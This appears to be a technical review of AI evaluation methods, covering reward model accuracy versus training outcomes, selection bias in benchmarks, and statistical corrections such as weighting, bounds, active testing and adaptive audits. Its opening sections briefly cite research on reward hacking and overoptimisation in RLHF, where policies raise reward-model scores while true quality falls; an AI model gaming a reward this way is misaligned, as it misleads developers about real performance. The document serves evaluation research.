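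Wen and colleagues found that overoptimisation varied a lot between reward models of similar accuracy. With one gold model, true scores hardly fell as n increased, but with another they fell noticeably for nearly every reward model tested. The researchers suggest that independent normal errors can explain the first case but not the second.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models on 1,000 prompts, with n up to 405. The standard Bradley–Terry model scored its own choices higher than the other two models scored theirs, but the gold model scored the Bradley–Terry choices lowest. The table of accuracies predicts the same reversal for reward models with larger errors. But a gold model also has errors, so these experiments measure agreement between reward models, not human satisfaction.

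### Does pair accuracy predict results?

Pair accuracy can predict best-of-n performance well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to questions on mathematics, programming, facts and other subjects. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

The responses came from a fairly weak language model, chosen because stronger models got too many of the 16 right. The correlation therefore applies when the responses differ enough for the choice among them to matter. It also covers reward models with a wide range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation.

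The results for training were less encouraging. The researchers trained the same policy with PPO using 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on the tasks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good ones that matched the policy | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three poor ones that matched the policy | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
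| Five that did not match | 65.6 to 72.9 | 49.2 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The last group consists of reward models built on a different language model or trained on different kinds of prompts. The one with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.9, improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while one with a score of 55.6 improved it by 6.6 points.

The choice of reward models affects whether the benchmark seems to predict training results here. Across all 17, the published scores correlate with the PPO results at +0.72. Without the three poor reward models, the correlation is −0.72. For the remaining 14, the scores still correlate with the best-of-16 results at +0.66.

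In this experiment, the reward models with the highest scores happened to be the ones that didn't match the policy, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. The nine good reward models that did match gave results within 1.2 points of each other after training. The benchmark therefore identified very bad reward models but couldn't rank the good ones.

Developers mostly choose between decent reward models, so the result for a narrow range is more relevant to them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also found that, among top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models on the original RewardBench and seven newer benchmarks. The scores correlated overall, but a rise from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench didn't reliably come with higher scores on the newer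 benchmarks.

Even a large failure in training may not show up in a reward model's pair accuracy. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same small policy twice, once with each of two reward models that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. Both reward models gave steadily rising scores during training, but on separate tests one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

The choice of test prompts also affects how well a reward model's accuracy predicts improvement. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on mathematical prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n improvement in mathematics, compared with 0.29 for accuracy on chat prompts. With PPO, the correlation for mathematical prompts was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also affects performance on others.

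More specialised tests can help, but the evidence for them is often thin. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models adapt to individual users. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-n and at 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. Both correlations are low, though higher than those for two rival benchmarks, and the exact values suggest that the comparison included only six reward models.

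Another approach is to account for how much each error harms training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that versions of accuracy that do this were better at predicting which reward model would produce the best policy, but it still describes reliable evaluation of reward models as an open problem.

### Accuracy on other people's preferences

A test set often comes from the same dataset as the training data, so the two share annotators, instructions and kinds of prompt. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, examined how far accuracy on such a test carries over to other datasets. They used weak-to-strong training, in which a larger model learns from the labels of a smaller one and is meant to outperform it. This setup stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

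The researchers trained reward models on one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness and tested them on others about the same quality. One method made the larger model 1.48 points more accurate than its teacher on its training dataset, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another. A reward model trained with a different method was slightly more accurate than its teacher on its training dataset and 4.7 points more accurate on a second, but 2.6 points less accurate on a third.

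Testing on a single dataset can also make a reward model look worse than it is. A third method produced a reward model that was 15.7 points less accurate than its teacher on the original dataset, but 10.0 and 6.3 points more accurate on two others. A developer who tested only on the original dataset would have rejected it.

These comparisons all use pair accuracy, so they show how much that figure depends on the dataset, even before anyone uses the reward model to choose responses or train another model. Some of the differences may also come from differing preferences among annotators, in which case no single reward model could do well on every dataset.

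### Choosing within a prompt and across prompts

Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt. A judge that gives high scores to all answers to easy questions and low scores to all answers to hard ones may agree well with human ratings overall, but it may be unable to identify the best of 16 answers to one question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) warns about this problem in language models used as judges. Pair accuracy avoids it by comparing only responses to the same prompt.

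Developers also use reward models to pick training data from a large pool of prompts and responses, and for this use pair accuracy has the opposite weakness. Suppose people rate two responses to prompt A at 4 and 3, and two to prompt B at 2 and 1. A reward model that scores the better response to each prompt 1 and the worse one 0 has perfect pair accuracy. But if a developer keeps the two highest-scoring responses, they get one from each prompt, with an average rating of 3, while keeping both responses to A would give an average of 3.5.

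In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured this effect on real data. They trained reward models in several ways, used each to select the top 30% of responses from a pool, and compared the selected responses' average human ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. The model with the highest pair accuracy, 76.1%, had learned only how responses to the same prompt compare. A model that had also learned each prompt's average rating had 75.3% pair accuracy, but its selected responses were rated 0.118 points higher on average (interval 0.072 to 0.160).

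They also took six existing reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged, so pair accuracy stays the same. But the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. That loss is substantial, since responses selected using the original scores had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice.

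In another of their experiments, the reward model with the highest pair accuracy also selected the best responses. It had again learned average ratings, but from a different dataset, and this time learning them also improved its accuracy within prompts.

In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's comparison of nine scorers, choosing a scorer by the quality of the responses it selected gave slightly better results on new prompts (by 0.040 points) than choosing one by pair accuracy. That advantage disappeared when they removed the 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. Pair accuracy can't use these ties because neither response in a pair is better. But four equally good responses may all belong in a training set, while four equally bad ones may not, and a test without ties can't show whether a reward model distinguishes these cases.

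## How can selection be corrected for or designed out?

An evaluator who knows how likely each case was to enter a test set can undo the filter with simple arithmetic. Suppose an old model answered 1,000 questions and failed 200 of them. To test a new model, the evaluator keeps all 200 failures and draws 80 of the other 800 at random. (The numbers are invented.)

| Old model's result | Questions | Kept | New model solves | Each kept question counts as |
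|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 200 | 200 (100%) | 60 (30%) | 1 |
| Passed | 800 | 80 (10%) | 76 (95%) | 10 |

The raw score is 136 out of 280, or 49%. But each of the 80 questions stands for ten in the original pool, so the new model would probably solve about 760 of the 800. Adding the 60 it solved among the old failures gives 820 out of 1,000, or 82%.

The old model may have failed some of the 200 questions by bad luck, but this doesn't affect the result, because a question's chance of being kept depended on the recorded answer, which the evaluator has.

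### Weighting by known chances

This method is inverse probability weighting. Let z be 1 if the new model solves a question and 0 if it doesn't, let π be the question's chance of entering the test set S, and let N be the number of questions in the pool. The estimated accuracy is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in S} \frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

A question that would add z to the sum if the evaluator tested the whole pool is sampled with probability π and then adds z/π. Otherwise it adds nothing, so on average it adds π × z/π = z. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The same weights, 1/π, work for other measures, such as recall, which becomes the weighted number of hits divided by the weighted number of positive cases. The Begg and Greenes correction is this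 method with two groups.

The disadvantage is that small chances make the estimate noisy. If questions enter independently of each other, its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i^2 \, \frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}$$

A solved question with a 50% chance of entering adds 1 to this sum, and one with a 1% chance adds 99. The evaluator in the example draws a fixed number of questions, so the formula differs slightly, but the effect is similar. The table assumes that the new model would solve 95% of the 800.

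| Questions drawn from the 800 | Each counts as | Effect of one more wrong answer | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | −0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 80 | 10 | −1 point | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 40 | −4 points | 3.9 points |
| 8 | 100 | −10 points | 6.1 points |

With 80 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 86%, so the evaluator can't yet tell whether the new model is better than the old one, which scored 80%. A simple random sample of 280 questions would have been about as precise but included only about 56 of the old model's failures. Her sample let her study all 200 failures without losing precision on the overall score.

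### Cases that had no chance of being tested

If the evaluator tests none of the 800 questions that the old model passed, no weight can represent them. The new model solves 60 of the 200 she did test, and it could solve anywhere from none to all of the rest. Its accuracy on the full pool is therefore between 6% and 86%. The economist Charles Manski is known for promoting bounds of this kind. If the tested kinds of case make up a share s of the pool, and accuracy on them is p, then

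$$s\,p \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; s\,p + (1 - s)$$

The width of the range is 1 − s, the untested share. Testing more questions of the kind already tested would not narrow it, but an assumption about the untested questions could.

| Assumption about the new model | Accuracy on all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 6% to 86% |
| It does at least as well on the old model's passes as on its failures | 30% to 86% |
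| It solves at least 90% of what the old model solved | 78% to 86% |

The second assumption is usually safe, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. The third is riskier. In the earlier example of two models that solved 80 and 70 of 100 questions, the second solved only 75% of the questions the first solved. Testing 80 random questions narrows the range about as much as the third assumption does, and it requires no assumption about how the models are related.

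### Estimating the chances

When people choose the cases, nobody knows each case's chance of being included, but an evaluator can try to estimate it from records. For example, if users rated some of a company's 1,000 conversations, the evaluator could try to estimate from the company's records how likely each conversation was to be rated.

| Length | Conversations | Rated | Failures among the rated | Each rated one counts as |
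|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 800 | 80 (10%) | 8 (10%) | 10 |
| Long | 200 | 100 (50%) | 30 (30%) | 2 |

The failure rate among rated conversations is 38/180, or 21%. Weighting each conversation by the inverse of its estimated chance of being rated lowers the failure rate to 14%, because users rated long conversations more often and long conversations also failed more often.

This estimate is right only if users rate failures and successes of the same length equally often. If they were three times as likely to rate a failure as a success, then by the counting rule for filters, the odds of failure in both rows are three times too high, and the true overall failure rate is 5.4%. If they were half as likely to rate a failure, perhaps because many failures look fine to them, the true rate is 24%. The company's records would look the same in all three cases, so it should report the result for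 a range of plausible ratios or have people check a random sample of the unrated conversations.

Including more features, such as language and topic, makes the assumption more believable. But the evaluator then usually needs a statistical model of who gives ratings, and errors in that model lead to wrong weights. Finer groups also contain fewer rated conversations. If users rated only one of 100 conversations in a group, that one gets a weight of 100. If they rated none, the evaluator can only calculate bounds for that group.

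### Heckman's correction

Heckman's correction allows selection to depend on the outcome through factors that nobody recorded. In exchange, it assumes a particular shape for their distribution. The first step models selection: a case enters the data if Zγ + V is above zero, where Z holds recorded features, γ their effects, and V everything else that affects selection. Suppose that V and U, the unrecorded influences on the outcome, follow a joint normal distribution, and V has a standard deviation of 1. The bias term in Heckman's wage equation then becomes

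$$E(U \mid X, S) = c\,\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\varphi(Z\gamma)}{\Phi(Z\gamma)}$$

Here φ is the standard normal density, Φ is the cumulative distribution (which gives the chance of selection), and c measures how strongly U and V vary together. The second step adds λ to the outcome regression, which estimates c and removes the bias. λ is large for cases that were unlikely to be selected and approaches zero for cases that were almost certain to be selected.

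Suppose a website asks users to score answers from 1 to 10, and shows a random half of them a more prominent request. Of those who see it, 50% respond, with an average score of 6.5. Only 10% of the others respond, with an average of 6.0. The values of λ for these response rates are 0.798 and 1.755, so the average score rises by 0.5 as λ falls by 0.957. Extending this line to λ = 0, where everyone would respond, gives an average of 6.9, which suggests that dissatisfied users are more willing to respond.

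The last step is an extrapolation, because the response rate never exceeded 50%. Without assuming a normal distribution, the evaluator knows only that the true average is between 3.75 and 8.25, because the half of users who did not respond to the prominent request could have given any score from 1 to 10. The estimate is also wrong if the prominent request annoys people into giving lower scores.

Many datasets have no variable that, like the random request, affects who responds but not what they think of the answer. λ then depends only on features already in the regression, so the correction relies entirely on the exact shape of the normal distribution, and the resulting estimates are often unstable.

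### Stratified sampling

An evaluator who sets each case's chance of being chosen herself doesn't need these assumptions. She can still favour informative cases, as long as she records those chances.

Fogliato and colleagues recommend the following procedure for a large pool of unlabelled images.

1. Predict how likely the tested model is to be right on each image, from its own confidence or from a stronger model's.
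2. Group images with similar predictions into strata (ten in their experiments).
3. Draw a random sample from each stratum, in proportion to its size.
4. Label these images, and average the results.

Stratified sampling helps because the sample always has the same mix of easy and hard cases as the pool. Suppose a model gets 95% right in one half of a pool and 45% in the other, so its overall accuracy is 70%. The variance of a single random result is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Stratifying removes the variance between the halves and leaves the average variance within them, which is about 0.15. 100 stratified labels therefore estimate accuracy as precisely as about 142 random ones.

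Neyman allocation takes more labels from strata where results vary more. In this example, it would take about 30 from the easy half and 70 from the hard half, and the estimate would be as precise as one from 164 random labels. But if the evaluator wrongly thinks the easy half is almost perfect and takes only five labels there, the estimate will be less precise than one from a simple random sample. Fogliato and colleagues saw this kind of mistake on a real dataset, where the allocation put too few labels in the high-confidence stratum. They therefore recommend proportional allocation unless the predictions are well calibrated.

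In tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, better sampling reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about ten on CIFAR-10, a set of simple photographs, and about five on photographs of cars. It saved no labels on Dmlab Frames, because the model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong.

### Active testing

In active testing, the evaluator chooses cases one at a time and can learn from each label before choosing the next. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, use a second model, called a surrogate, to estimate how large the tested model's error will be on each unlabelled case. The evaluator draws the next case at random, with chances proportional to these estimates. She then labels it and can retrain the surrogate. After M labels from a pool of N cases, she averages the errors, giving the m-th case the weight

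$$\text{weight} = 1 + \frac{1-r}{r} \times \frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

where r is the chance with which she drew it, divided by the average chance of all the cases still unlabelled at that point. If all remaining cases were equally likely, the weight is 1. If M is much smaller than N, a case that was twice as likely as the average gets a weight of about one half. When Kossen and colleagues left out the weights, the estimates clearly overstated the model's error.

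Ideally, each case's chance of being drawn would be proportional to its error. Error divided by chance would then be the same for every case, so a single label would give the exact answer. This would require knowing every error in advance, so the reduction in labels depends on how well the surrogate predicts the errors. Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on simpler image datasets, and about half as many on the harder CIFAR-100.

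Using the tested model as its own surrogate sometimes did worse than random sampling. If the model is confidently wrong, its mistakes have a very low chance of being sampled, and any that are sampled get a huge weight. Kossen and colleagues limited these weights by setting a minimum chance of sampling each case. They also found that a surrogate can work well because it makes different mistakes from the tested model, even if it isn't more accurate.

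Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation the method needs by showing the surrogate a few labelled examples once instead of retraining it. The surrogate could also be much smaller than the tested model. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 could guide the testing of the 70-billion-parameter version. The estimation error was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random sampling.

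The method failed in one case, when the larger Llama model served as its own surrogate on film reviews, because some reviews were mislabelled. Among the 136 reviews where the model's loss was highest, 67% of the labels were incorrect, and removing these reviews solved the problem. The smaller surrogate had worked on the same data. A strong surrogate probably gives a mislabelled review a very small chance of being selected, so the few that are selected have both a large apparent error and a large weight.

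### Combining a cheap judge with human labels

Often a language model can judge every response, while people can check only a few. Prediction-powered inference uses the model's judgments of all the responses, and uses the human checks to measure the model's bias.

Suppose a judge marks 84% of 10,000 responses as correct. People check a random 200 of them and accept 78%, while the judge accepts 85% of the same 200. The judge is too generous by seven points on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 84% − 7% = 77%. In general,

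$$\text{estimate} = \bar{z}_{\text{sample}} - \lambda\left(\bar{g}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{g}_{\text{all}}\right)$$

where z is the human verdict, g is the judge's, a bar means an average, and λ (unrelated to Heckman's) sets how much to rely on the judge. In the example λ is 1, and the estimate is 78% − (85% − 84%). For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is bad, because the term in brackets averages zero over random samples. If λ is zero, the evaluator ignores the judge.

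A good judge makes the estimate more precise. If people and the judge disagree on 18 of the 200 responses, the standard error falls from 2.9 to 2.1 points, about what 400 human checks would give without a judge. With the best choice of λ, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts.

A weak judge can make the estimate less precise. If the two sets of verdicts vary by similar amounts but have a correlation of only 0.3, setting λ to 1 raises the variance by 40%, while setting it to one half lowers it by 5%. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, therefore suggest one half as the cautious option. They also combine the method with active testing, by choosing to label the cases where the judge's predictions are likely to leave the largest error. In their experiments on images and numerical data,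 the combined method estimated the tested model's error more accurately than earlier methods and gave reliable confidence intervals with substantially fewer labels.

Fogliato and colleagues studied essentially the same correction under an older name, the difference estimator. On some datasets it was much worse than using the labels alone when the predictions were uncalibrated, but it was never worse once they were calibrated. However, the calibration used labels for half of each dataset, which an evaluator short of labels wouldn't have.

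### Audits that follow the failures

Some auditors want to know whether a system has a serious weakness and don't need its average performance. They look where they expect trouble, follow up on what they find and stop when they are convinced. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid for this kind of search, because an auditor who recomputes the p-value after every case and can continue indefinitely will eventually get a significant result even if the system is sound.

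In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) treat the audit as a series of bets. The audit tests the claim that the system reaches a required success rate in every group that makes up at least, say, 5% of cases. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. She chooses a group she suspects, draws a random case from it and bets that the system fails too often in that group.

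Suppose the required success rate is 80% and she bets that the true rate is 50%. A failure multiplies her stake by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a success multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the true rate is 80%, her stake stays the same on average, because 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is then at most one in 20, however she chooses the groups and whenever she stops. Four failures in a row would be enough, as would six failures in ten cases.

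In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, an auditor who already knew the weak group needed only 15 to 25 cases to prove that the system performed poorly on it. They also audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category. The automated auditor did not know the categories but learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

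The guarantee holds only if the auditor draws cases at random within the group she chooses, so a collection of hand-picked failures doesn't qualify. The audit also can't estimate average accuracy, because it doesn't record how likely each case was to be chosen. The auditor can use a second test to pass the system, but only after a number of cases fixed in advance. A pass shows that the system is robust only if her search would have found a weakness. In the simulations, auditors who didn't adapt their plans often passed systems that had weaknesses.

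### Scores that account for difficulty

Another approach adjusts the score for the difficulty of the questions each model received. Item response models, which come from educational testing, assume that

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ solves question } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If a = 1, a model with ability 1 has an 88% chance of answering a question of difficulty −1 correctly and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The model would get very different scores on an easy test and a hard test, but both scores should lead to the same estimate of its ability.

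Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated the discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) of the questions in six benchmarks from the results of 102 language models. They then tested other models adaptively, updating the estimate of a model's ability after each answer and picking the next question with the highest a²p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success. This favours questions that discriminate well and that the model has about an even chance of solving.

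Hofmann and colleagues checked the scores by using each model's rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same skill. With ten questions per benchmark, the average error was 20.0 places for accuracy on random questions, 14.1 for ability estimated from random questions and 10.1 for the full adaptive method. With 500 questions, the adaptive method's advantage over accuracy on random questions shrank from 9.9 places to 0.8. On MMLU, the adaptive method gave better predictions and steadier scores than random sampling, even when random sampling used fifty times as many questions.

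Adaptive selection also avoided mislabelled questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 of them on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. An item response model gives a mislabelled question low discrimination if strong models do no better on it than weak ones, so adaptive selection rarely picks it. Filtering by failure has the opposite effect and raises the share of mislabelled questions.

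The method assumes that a single number describes a model's ability on a benchmark, and that each question's difficulty is the same for new models as for old ones. Questions that none of the 102 models solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so the method can't measure a stronger model's ability precisely until someone refits the difficulties with newer models. The tests covered models at various stages of training, the largest with 65 billion parameters, so the savings could differ for today's best models.

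### Pruning a benchmark without changing the ranking

SMART filtering is simpler because every model takes the same shortened test. In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024) used seven strong open models to decide which questions to drop. They removed most of the questions that all seven models answered correctly with high confidence, all those the seven could answer from the options alone, and half of each cluster of very similar questions. This shortened three benchmarks by 34% to 69%.

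They then compared the rankings of 29 models before and after, and found rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between 0.951 and 0.978. If there were no ties, the lower value means that about ten of the 406 pairs of models changed order. This is reassuring for broad comparisons, but many of the models were far apart to begin with, so it is weaker evidence about the order of top models with similar scores.

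After filtering, the best model's score fell from 93.9% to 83.0% on one benchmark and from 84.1% to 74.3% on MMLU. Gupta and colleagues kept a random tenth of the easy questions and marked them, so an evaluator could undo that part of the filter by counting each one ten times. This correction doesn't work for the questions they removed completely.

They also warn that the shortened test may contain a larger share of questions with wrong answer keys, as happens when a test keeps only the questions that models got wrong. An item response model can give these questions little weight, but the shortened test counts every question equally.

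### What to report

Most of these corrections are possible only if the people who built the test set kept records and published them. For the example at the start of this section, a complete statement could look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Source pool | 1,000 questions, drawn at random from those users asked in March |
| Filter | Kept every question the old model failed on one attempt, and a random 10% of those it passed |
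| Models used in the filter | The old model, with its exact version and settings |
| Counts | Kept 200 of 200 failures and 80 of 800 passes, and dropped 720 questions |
| Score on the selected set | 49% |
| Score for the source pool | 82%, with a 95% interval from 78% to 86% |

Weighting can only recover the score on the source pool, so it matters what that pool contains. If experts wrote the 1,000 questions for a difficult exam, the 82% describes performance on questions of that kind, not in everyday use. Readers also need to know which models were used for filtering so that they can recognise unfair comparisons involving those models or their close relatives.

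Outsiders can calculate limits on a filter's effect without the dropped questions if they know how many attempts were logged and how many questions passed. Humanity's Last Exam reports both counts, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the models' overconfidence the filter could explain.

If a test's builders don't know each question's chance of being kept, they can set aside a random sample of the pool before filtering and publish every model's score on it. For a model with 82% accuracy, a sample of 100 questions from a large pool gives a standard error of about four percentage points, and a sample of 400 gives about two. The sample must include questions that seem too easy, and the builders must check its answer key the same way they check the rest of the test.
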